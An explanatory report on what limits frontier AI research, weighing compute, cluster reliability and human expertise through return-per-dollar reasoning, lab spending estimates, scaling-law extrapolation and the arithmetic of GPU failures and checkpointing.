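# What limits frontier AI research: compute, cluster reliability, or human insight and feedback

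## What it means for one input to limit AI research

Frontier AI research is the work of building and improving the most capable AI models. A handful of companies, usually called frontier labs, do most of it; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They spend their money on computing power, mainly from GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of training); on the engineering that makes thousands of GPUs work together as a cluster; and on people, who supply the ideas and much of the feedback models learn from. Insiders and outside analysts disagree about which of these inputs limits research.

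A lab that misjudges which input limits its research will hire when it should buy chips, or the reverse. Good policy also depends on which input is the limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes from one lab's record that regulators have reason to restrict the compute that labs use for research and development (R&D). That argument would be weak if labs were short of researchers rather than chips.

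### How labs make a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the lab feeds it an enormous amount of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. Engineers usually measure a training run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

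Reinforcement learning (RL) addresses that problem. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, many times, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The task, its tools and its grader together form an RL environment. Somebody has to build these environments, and the grader has to be right, because the model will learn whatever earns the score. Finally, the lab evaluates the model on safety tests and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and uses the results to decide what to try next.

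Most research happens before the full-size training run. A researcher has an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a change in the network's design, and tries it on a small model. If it helps, the team repeats the test on larger models, since some gains disappear with scale. After these tests, the lab combines the ideas that still help into one large final run.

Experiments and other development work cost far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs behind released models. The shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending in stock-market filings. The rest went to experiments, synthetic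 data and unreleased models. These estimates are rough. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted each published model's training FLOP into dollars by assuming a GPU rental price and a level of utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical computing capacity that training uses. One MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of that company's training total, and without the Hailuo family MiniMax's final-run share falls to 12.2%. Even with these uncertainties, final runs are the smaller part of the spending.

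"Compute" is therefore ambiguous in this debate. Training compute goes into the run that produces a model, and experiment compute goes into working out what that run should contain. One can fall while the other rises. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks inputs to AI, argues that OpenAI used less compute in the final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but probably more in developing it overall, because the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs further into human labour, experiment compute, training compute, data, and the inference compute that runs AI models as research assistants, and treats a shortage of any one as a possible limit on progress.

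### Return per dollar

The bottleneck in AI research is the input on which a little extra spending would speed research up most. This definition is easier to test than the everyday one, whatever is in short supply, because a lab will always say that it could use more of everything. Let research output R depend on inputs X₁, X₂ and so on, with prices p₁, p₂ and so on. One extra dollar spent on input i buys 1/pᵢ units, and each unit adds ∂R/∂Xᵢ to output, so the return on that dollar is (∂R/∂Xᵢ)/pᵢ. The bottleneck is the input for which this ratio is highest.

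A hypothetical lab rents 20,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour and employs 200 researchers at $1 million a year each, all costs included. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the GPUs cost 20,000 × $2.50 × 8,760, or $438 million. The researchers cost $200 million, so compute makes up 69% of the $638 million budget. The rental price is realistic, since Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put the GPU bill between $263 million and $526 million. The split is also plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models.

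One GPU costs the example lab $21,900 a year, so a researcher costs as much as 46 GPUs. For this lab, the dispute is therefore whether it would learn more next year by adding a 201st researcher or 46 GPUs.

Research can need both researchers and GPUs while only one of them limits it at a given time. Suppose that each of the example lab's 200 researchers has enough good ideas to keep 150 GPUs busy. Together they could use 30,000 GPUs, but the lab has only 20,000. Compute is the limit, because another GPU would be used immediately, while another researcher would only lengthen the queue. If the lab rents 10,000 more GPUs, for $219 million a year, the queue disappears and researchers become the limit, because any further GPU would sit idle until the lab hired someone to use it. Output would still be zero without either input, but the return on the next dollar spent on each has changed.

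Real research is less rigid than this, because a researcher who is short of GPUs can run smaller tests or think harder about which to run. Tadepalli uses a smoother formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If it held for the example lab, and if all the lab's GPUs did research, another $1 million would raise progress by about 0.28% when spent on researchers and by about 0.10% when spent on GPUs. Researchers would be the bottleneck by a wide margin, even though more GPUs would also raise progress. This result depends on the exponents, because with 0.31 for labour and 0.69 for compute the two returns would be equal and there would be no bottleneck.

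That equality arises because those exponents match the lab's budget shares, and Cunningham and colleagues show why they match. A firm that minimises its costs keeps moving money towards the input with the higher return until the returns are equal. At that point each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. A lab that knew its own returns and could buy everything freely at the going price would therefore have no bottleneck for long. A bottleneck lasts only if something keeps the lab from adjusting its spending. The chips may be sold out, as they often were in 2026, the right people may take a year to recruit, or the managers may have misjudged their returns. So a claim that a lab is short of one input raises the question of what prevents the lab from buying more of it.

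Labs could best test which input limits them by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues concede that this is expensive. They suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. To identify a bottleneck, a lab would then need to divide each expected gain by its cost. Suppose managers at the example lab expect 30% more progress from doubling the researchers, which costs $200 million, and 50% more from doubling the compute, which costs $438 million. The gain per million dollars is 0.15% for researchers and 0.11% for compute, so researchers rank first even though doubling the compute brings the larger total gain. Managers' guesses about a doubling are also an unreliable guide to the effect of a small increase.

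### The rival accounts

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019), is the classic statement of the belief that compute drives progress. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have beaten, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, deep search defeated Kasparov in 1997 while most specialists were still trying to encode an understanding of the game. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

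His explanation is based on the exponential fall in the price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the compute they have today were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. By then, the hand-built system has plateaued, and its complexity makes it harder to scale.

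Sutton's essay does not settle what limits AI research now, though many people cite it as if it did. It compares kinds of method over decades in which compute kept getting cheaper. A lab with a fixed budget this year has to choose between more chips and more people to invent general methods, as people once invented search and self-play. The essay does support suspicion of research whose value depends on compute staying scarce. Epoch AI makes a more modest case for compute that fits the lab's choice better. It argues that large training runs need compute, and so do the experiments that lead to further progress.

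Another view is that compute matters, but the limit is the reliability of the clusters that supply it. Thousands of GPUs working on one run depend on each other, so a single fault can stop them all while the lab keeps paying for the hours. Denain and Wu describe part of this mechanism, though they do not argue that it limits research. They write that experiments lose GPU time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, and tend to use the hardware less well than final runs do. On this view, a dollar spent repairing the cluster returns more than a dollar spent enlarging it. If training at the example lab moved forward for 90% of the clock time and engineers raised that to 95%, the gain would equal about 1,100 extra GPUs, worth $24 million a year, so any fix that cost less than that would be a better buy than more chips.

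The remaining account holds that expertise and the design of data and rewards are decisive, at least once a lab has enough compute to compete. Its closest public advocate is Beren Millidge, who argued in a 2025 essay that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues take the argument seriously. They read it as covering both the filtering of pre-training text, which they expect to be a one-time gain, and the data and environments for later training, which labs are only beginning to learn how to build well. As they report it, Millidge's claim does not include a compute threshold. The claim that compute stops mattering beyond a certain point is stronger, and supporting it requires evidence that returns to GPUs fall while returns to better rewards hold up.

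### Whose limit

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. A researcher who waits two days for GPUs is short of compute, but that may reflect how managers divide the cluster, and another team could be wasting chips on weak projects. Researchers' complaints are therefore good evidence about how the lab allocates compute but weak evidence about whether it should buy more.

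An input that one lab can easily buy more of can still limit the field as a whole. One lab can double its compute by outbidding another, but the total stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so the leading labs may have room to take a larger share. But it also argues that continued scaling would require the world to build compute faster, which would take dramatic economic changes because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

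A shortage of compute for serving customers is different from a shortage for research, although both uses draw on the same chips. Headlines about a "compute crunch" seldom make this distinction. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic moved to secure more compute in response to rapidly growing demand for its models, and that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company in Anthropic's position is short of compute for serving users, which may or may not affect its researchers. OpenAI's spending gives an idea of how much compute goes to customers. It has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. R&D was projected to take $9 billion that year, so nearly half the budget must have gone elsewhere, presumably mostly to running models for customers.

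### What counts as progress

Calculating return per dollar also requires measuring the return. Research output has no natural unit, so analysts mostly judge it by the models it produces. The Epoch Capabilities Index (Capabilities Index) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the number of benchmarks as 37. Cunningham and colleagues relate the index to the natural logarithm of training compute and find a slope of roughly 6.5, so ten times the compute is associated with about 15 more points, and twice the compute with about 4.5. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

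An index made of benchmarks measures progress on tasks that are easy to grade. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such narrow capabilities, including those useful for AI research, could accelerate while broader ones that matter to the economy lag behind. A lab might then look limited by compute when judged by the index, but by data on messy real-world work when judged by what its customers want.

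Another common measure is algorithmic efficiency, which tracks how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that pre-training efficiency triples each year, which means the compute required falls to a third. An estimate for the whole development process is tenfold. Analysts usually get these figures by crediting better algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain. This method assumes that a good idea helps small and large models equally. Work by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that the gains depend on scale, with pre-training efficiency improving by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues sketch, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better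 algorithms add nothing until compute grows. If real progress is anything like this, dividing the credit between researchers and compute is partly arbitrary.

Knowing when a change happened does not establish its cause either. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including the Capabilities Index. The data fitted best with a separate trend for models that reason at length before answering. Those models arrived within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning and more compute for running models, so either compute or reward design could explain the speed-up.

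METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an answer can depend on the choice of measure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether Anthropic's research had sped up. Its main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these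 figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The explanation of the speed-up depends just as much on definitions. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli replies that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. When he counts that compute, his estimate of the share due to AI falls below half.

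## How much compute an idea needs before it can be tested

The less compute each test needs, the more ideas a lab can test on the chips it has. A test needs enough GPUs to hold the model in memory, and enough to finish training while the result is still useful. The minimum cluster size is the larger of these two GPU counts.

### The minimum cluster

During training, GPUs hold more than the model. In a common set-up, each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes up 2 bytes, and so does its gradient, which indicates which way to adjust it. The optimiser, which makes the adjustments, also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the parameter and two running averages of 4 bytes each, bringing the total to 16 bytes per parameter. The training state of a model with 1 trillion parameters is therefore 16 trillion bytes, which fills 200 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. For a model with 7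 billion parameters, it is 112 GB, which requires two of these GPUs.

The real number is higher, because GPUs also need room for the intermediate results of each calculation. Engineers also need software to divide the training state between GPUs. One method, ZeRO, gives each GPU a slice of the state instead of a full copy. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that ZeRO's inventors used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second, equal to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, but that the total FLOP they used was negligible. Methods of this kind leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so a few training steps on a large cluster are enough to test them. Nine of the 36 innovations in the study used negligible FLOP.

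Most ideas change what the model learns, so testing them means training a model long enough to see the difference. Training takes roughly 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. A run that needs F FLOP and must finish within T seconds requires F/(s × T) GPUs, where s is the number of FLOP each GPU performs per second. The calculations below assume that s is 4 × 10¹⁴.

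The longest sensible training time T is about nine months. Epoch AI argues against training for longer on economic grounds. Frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach that limit around 2027. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP lasting nine months needs about 1,060 GPUs. But nine months is a long time to wait for an experiment's result, and finishing the same run in two weeks takes about 20,700 GPUs, slightly more than the example lab has.

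Finishing a training run on time usually takes more GPUs than fitting it in memory. Suppose the trillion-parameter model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most from a training budget. The run takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finishing it in nine months requires about 12,700 GPUs, compared with 200 for memory. The gap is narrower for a mixture-of-experts model, which needs memory for all its parameters but does much less arithmetic because it uses only some of them on each token.

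### How many tests a year

The example lab's 20,000 GPUs supply 175 million GPU-hours a year. If the lab used them for nothing else, it could complete the following numbers of runs.

| Run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4,100 | $10,200 | 43,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 408,000 | $1.0 million | 430 |
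| Large run | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $17.4 million | 25 |

The second model is ten times the size of the first but takes a hundred times as much compute, because it is also trained on ten times as many tokens. The number of ideas a researcher needs to keep 150 GPUs busy, as the earlier example assumed, therefore depends on the size of the tests. In a year, those GPUs could run about 320 tests at 7 billion parameters, nearly one a day, or three at 70 billion. Few researchers have a good new idea every day, but many could think of more than three a year, so a lab whose ideas need 70-billion-parameter tests will run short of GPUs long before one whose ideas can be tested at 7 billion.

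The assumed speed is optimistic, at about 40% of the theoretical peak that Denain and Wu use for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. They assume that labs reach 15% to 35% of that peak when pre-training on H800s. At 25%, the example lab would have enough compute for about 27,000 small tests or 16 large runs. Reinforcement learning uses the hardware even less efficiently, because much of the work is running the model rather than training it, so the same number of operations takes more GPU-hours.

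Measuring the result also takes compute. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, HELM, a broad set of benchmarks that Stanford released in 2022, took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours for each open model. Evaluating a model at the top of that range, with about 175 billion parameters, took about as many GPU-hours as training the 7-billion-parameter test model. Newer benchmarks, in which the model works as an agent on long tasks, give noisier scores, and repeating them to get a reliable answer multiplies the compute needed.

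Frontier labs have far more compute than the example lab. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to R&D. Half of its year-end capacity would be enough for about 1,100 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each in a year.

Frontier training runs have also grown. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours. The same half of OpenAI's capacity could complete roughly 20 to 90 runs of that size a year. If a convincing test must use a fixed fraction of the final run's compute, a lab whose cluster and final run both grow tenfold can test no more ideas than before. For this reason, some estimates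 of how far researchers can replace compute measure it by the number of frontier-sized experiments it can support.

### Testing small and extrapolating

Labs avoid most of this cost by testing an idea on a series of small models and predicting what it would do for a large one. The prediction relies on a regularity called a scaling law. As training compute C grows, the model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve:

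L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L₀ is the error that no amount of training would remove. The constants a and b depend on the training method. The exponent b sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the error. For both its current method and the new idea, a team trains models of increasing size, each with the best balance of parameters and data for its compute budget. It then fits a curve to each set of results and uses it to predict the loss at the scale it cares about.

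At the example lab, runs of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP would take about 7,700 GPU-hours in total. Running the series for both methods would cost about $39,000, or 0.2% of the price of one run at 10²⁵ FLOP. But the lab would have to extrapolate a thousandfold, from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. With an exponent near 0.09, an error of 0.003 in measuring it would shift the predicted loss by as much as changing the compute by about 25%. Many useful ideas bring a gain equivalent to little more compute than that, so a lab may need larger runs to confirm a modest gain even when the curve fits well.

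A lab cannot rely on an exponent from someone else's paper, because the values differ between studies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, close to the result of an earlier study that used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Hoffmann and others found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible error at the first value and 30% at the second.

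The settings of the training run also have to suit each size of model. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that works well for a small model can make a large one learn badly or fail altogether, and searching for the best rate at full size would take many full-size runs. Instead, the team can find the best rate at several small sizes and fit a curve through them, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Or it can rescale the network's starting values and step sizes so that the best learning rate stays roughly the same as the network widens, then tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

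Bad settings can make a good idea look bad. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simpler optimiser than Adam, was inherently worse for training language models. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings, though they found it nearly impossible to scale a model trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 examples. Bad settings are especially likely to affect tests of a new method, because the established method it is compared with has had years of tuning.

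Reinforcement learning adds a problem that changing the settings cannot fix. If a small model never completes a task, it never earns a reward, so the experiment cannot show whether the training method works. Researchers can use easier tasks, but then they have to assume the result carries over to harder ones.

### Ideas that pay only at scale

An idea's value can be measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. If the old and new methods have the same scaling exponent, this factor is the same at every scale, so a small test correctly predicts the gain in a large run. If the new method's exponent b′ is larger than the old method's exponent b, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − b/b′), where C is the old method's compute. A small test then understates the idea's value at larger scales.

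An earlier analysis of published models estimated that better algorithms made pre-training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small model and measured how much compute it then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combining the improvements, including the change of basic design, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older design, although multiplying the separate results predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

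They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which underlies almost all language models today, processes a whole passage at once. The Transformer's advantage grew from a factor of about 8 to 29 as they lowered the target loss. When they restored the older versions of four Transformer components, the exponent stayed almost the same, so those components gave about the same gain at every size.

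Extending these curves to the compute of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. Switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and balancing parameters and data better accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, the two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

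Training a 29-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 extrapolates a trend across a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gain when they vary the difference in exponents by 25% either way, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. They also left out data selection and everything after 2023, including reinforcement learning. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This estimate covers different years and uses a different measure, so it does not directly contradict Gundlach and colleagues' result, but it does suggest that progress at modest scale can be fast.

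Chinchilla scaling is the clearest case of an idea that a small test would have missed. In 2020, Kaplan and others fitted scaling laws to small models and concluded that a lab with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann and others showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, which became known as Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to the small size of the models, a failure to count some of their parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of every run. The two recipes perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan tested, but at 2023 levels of compute, a lab that followed Kaplan's would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. Nobody knows how many labs followed it.

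The Transformer's history is less alarming for a lab with few GPUs. Its advantage was already visible in models small enough to train on one machine, and a series of tests showed that the advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some ideas hurt small models but help large ones, though neither of their two main examples does this. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method's gain grew at the same rate but it only broke even at 10²² FLOP, it would need about 11 times as much compute as the old method at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about one-eleventh as much at 10²⁵. A team that ran only one small test would drop the method, but a team that ran the whole series could see the gap closing, provided that its measurements were precise and the trend continued.

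The measured gain from an idea also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which its advantage stays at a factor of two. A lab choosing what to build next should therefore test an idea against its own current method, because its models may already have a large gain measured against an older one.

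### How much compute past ideas used

Published papers give some evidence of how much compute it takes to test an idea. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, leading open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs. At the example lab's assumed speed and price, that much compute would take 28 GPU-hours and cost about $70.

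About half of the 36 innovations Barnett examined would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would obstruct both the discovery of better algorithms and the benefits from them. They disagree partly because Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues find that two changes produced most of the gain. A cap that allowed half of the innovations could therefore preserve nearly all of the progress or very little of it, depending on which ones it allowed.

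Barnett's figures also leave out much of the compute used to develop and test an idea. They cover the experiments that researchers published, but not the failed attempts that came before or the larger tests that later teams ran to check that the idea still worked at scale. They also omit innovations that closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed and kept to themselves. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of GPUs have little reason to save compute, so some could have reached the same result with less.

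In September 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, argued that important work does not need 10,000 GPUs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also pointed out how few GPUs past breakthroughs used. John Thickstun, another machine-learning researcher, replied to Papailiopoulos that the cost of entry has risen. Barnett's data support both positions. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments almost doubled annually. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and innovations that need real training runs will typically take 10²⁴ FLOP.

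A thousand GPUs is a tenth of the number that Papailiopoulos rejects. But renting them for a year at $2.50 per GPU per hour costs $22 million, which few university groups could pay. Renting eight costs $175,000. Part of the growth may reflect researchers using the larger clusters they now have. Either way, a researcher with eight GPUs may find it harder to convince others. *Chasing Compute*, which studied 6,517 papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) and surveyed 229 first authors, found that papers that used more computing power were more likely to be accepted. This is a correlation, and stronger teams may both attract more GPUs and write better papers.

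The two researchers' claims fit different stages of the work. Inventing a method can take little compute, but showing that a frontier lab should rely on it for its next model can take a great deal. Epoch AI argues that labs with little compute may be more willing to try risky methods, because they lose less when a run fails, but that testing whether a method scales favours the labs with the largest clusters.

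### How labs divide their research compute

The spending records are consistent with validation being expensive. As the previous section reported, final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and less than a quarter at MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figure depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI used press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The share of final runs would be 12% with one year and 8% with three, so this assumption hardly affects the conclusion.

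The estimate for the final runs is less certain. A cluster of 60,000 H100s running for 120 days at $2 per GPU-hour, near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, would cost about $350 million. That is most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to all the released models together. The estimate of the cluster's size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The reported spending includes a projection for the last quarter of 2024, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research.

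The final runs' share of spending also understates their share of operations, because experiments use GPUs less efficiently. If OpenAI's experiments had half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of operations instead of 9.6%. Experiments and other development work would still account for most of the operations.

A company that can learn what works from its rivals should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share on final training runs. Denain and Wu checked whether this is true of companies behind the frontier. MiniMax does spend a larger share, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to use as training data. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it can't settle whether the prediction is right.

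None of these figures separates small tests from large ones, or tests from synthetic data and unreleased models. The split between small and large tests matters to a lab trying to work out whether it is short of GPUs. Suppose the example lab reserves 10% of its compute for final runs and divides the rest equally between 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter tests. Each of its 200 researchers could run almost 100 small tests a year, but only one large test.

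## How much of a large cluster's time is lost to failures

The experiment counts in the previous section do not account for GPU failures. In a large training run, something breaks every few hours, and a single fault usually stops every GPU in the run. Engineers track the lost time with effective training time, the share of a run's clock time in which training moves forward.

### Why one fault stops every GPU

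A large training run splits each copy of the model across a group of GPUs and gives each group different text. At the end of each training step, the groups add their gradients together, and every copy makes the same adjustment. Engineers call this synchronous training because no GPU can start the next step until the sum is complete. When a GPU fails, its slice of the model and its part of the sum are missing, so the others sit idle. Training can't resume as soon as the GPU is replaced, because the usual communication software fixes the list of participating GPUs at the start. All the GPUs have to reconnect and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

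A job that runs on more GPUs stops more often. If each GPU accounts for λ failures an hour on average, and failures occur independently, then N GPUs have an average of N × λ failures an hour. The mean time between failures, M, is 1/(N × λ), so doubling the number of GPUs halves it.

The best-known public measurement of the failure rate comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the run had 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, or one unexpected interruption for every 50,700 of its 21.2 million GPU-hours. At this rate, a single GPU would average almost six years between unexpected interruptions. The example lab has 20,000 GPUs, so it would average one every 2.5 hours and have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through a whole day without any.

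This rate covers everything that stopped the run. By the report's count, GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 interruptions, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, found that failure rates in Meta's research clusters varied considerably over time, so a lab that plans around the rate from a good month will underestimate how many failures it has in worse months.

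### Finding the fault and restarting

After a failure, people or software have to notice it, find the faulty machine, replace it and restart the job. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, timed these stages at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. When a fault produced a clear error message, detecting it took about a minute and finding the machine took another 2 to 15 minutes. Restarting a job on about 10,000 GPUs often took more than 10 minutes.

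Hangs are harder to detect because the job stops making progress without reporting an error, and the standard communication software waits 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. Hangs made up about 10% of incidents on ByteDance's platform, and engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one by hand. At the example lab, 90 minutes with every GPU idle would waste 30,000 GPU-hours, or $75,000.

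ByteDance's engineers cut these delays by no longer keeping the cluster waiting while they find the exact cause of a failure. Their ByteRobust software checks the hardware every few seconds and detects a crashed network card within 30 seconds, whereas waiting for a timeout takes about 10 minutes. When a job hangs, the software compares what the processes on all the machines were doing, treats the majority as healthy, and removes the whole group of machines that contains the exceptions. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, such a group has eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. Temporarily losing the healthy ones wastes much less computing time than leaving the other GPUs idle.

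Spare machines that have already started up and passed their tests then take over. ByteDance needs few of them because machines rarely fail together. Four spares cover 99% of expected cases for a job on 1,024 machines. The engineers also stopped rebuilding the job's software environment every time they changed the code, which cut the restart time after a change from 768 seconds to 65 on 16,384 GPUs.

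### How often to save

Each restart also throws away the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces this loss, but saving itself interrupts training. Let c be the training time lost to each save and t the time between saves. Saving costs a fraction c/t of the run. A failure can strike at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys t/2 of work, and since failures come once every M, they cost t/(2M). The total loss is

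L(t) = c/t + t/(2M)

Its derivative, −c/t² + 1/(2M), is zero when

t = √(2cM)

John Young published this rule in 1974, and John Daly later refined it. At the best interval, the two losses are equal and their sum is √(2c/M).

For the example lab, M is 152 minutes. If a save takes one minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 152), or about 17 minutes, and the lab loses 11.5% of its time to saving and repeated work. A restart of R minutes adds a loss of roughly R/M, which is 6.6% for a 10-minute restart. The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 GPUs and for a save that takes 2.5 seconds, Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.

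| | 20,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 152 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Best interval, one-minute save | 17 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| Loss to saving and repeated work | 11.5% | 26% |
| Loss to 10-minute restarts | 6.6% | 33% |
| Effective training time, one-minute save | 82% | 41% |
| Best interval, 2.5-second save | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Effective training time, 2.5-second save | 91% | 62% |
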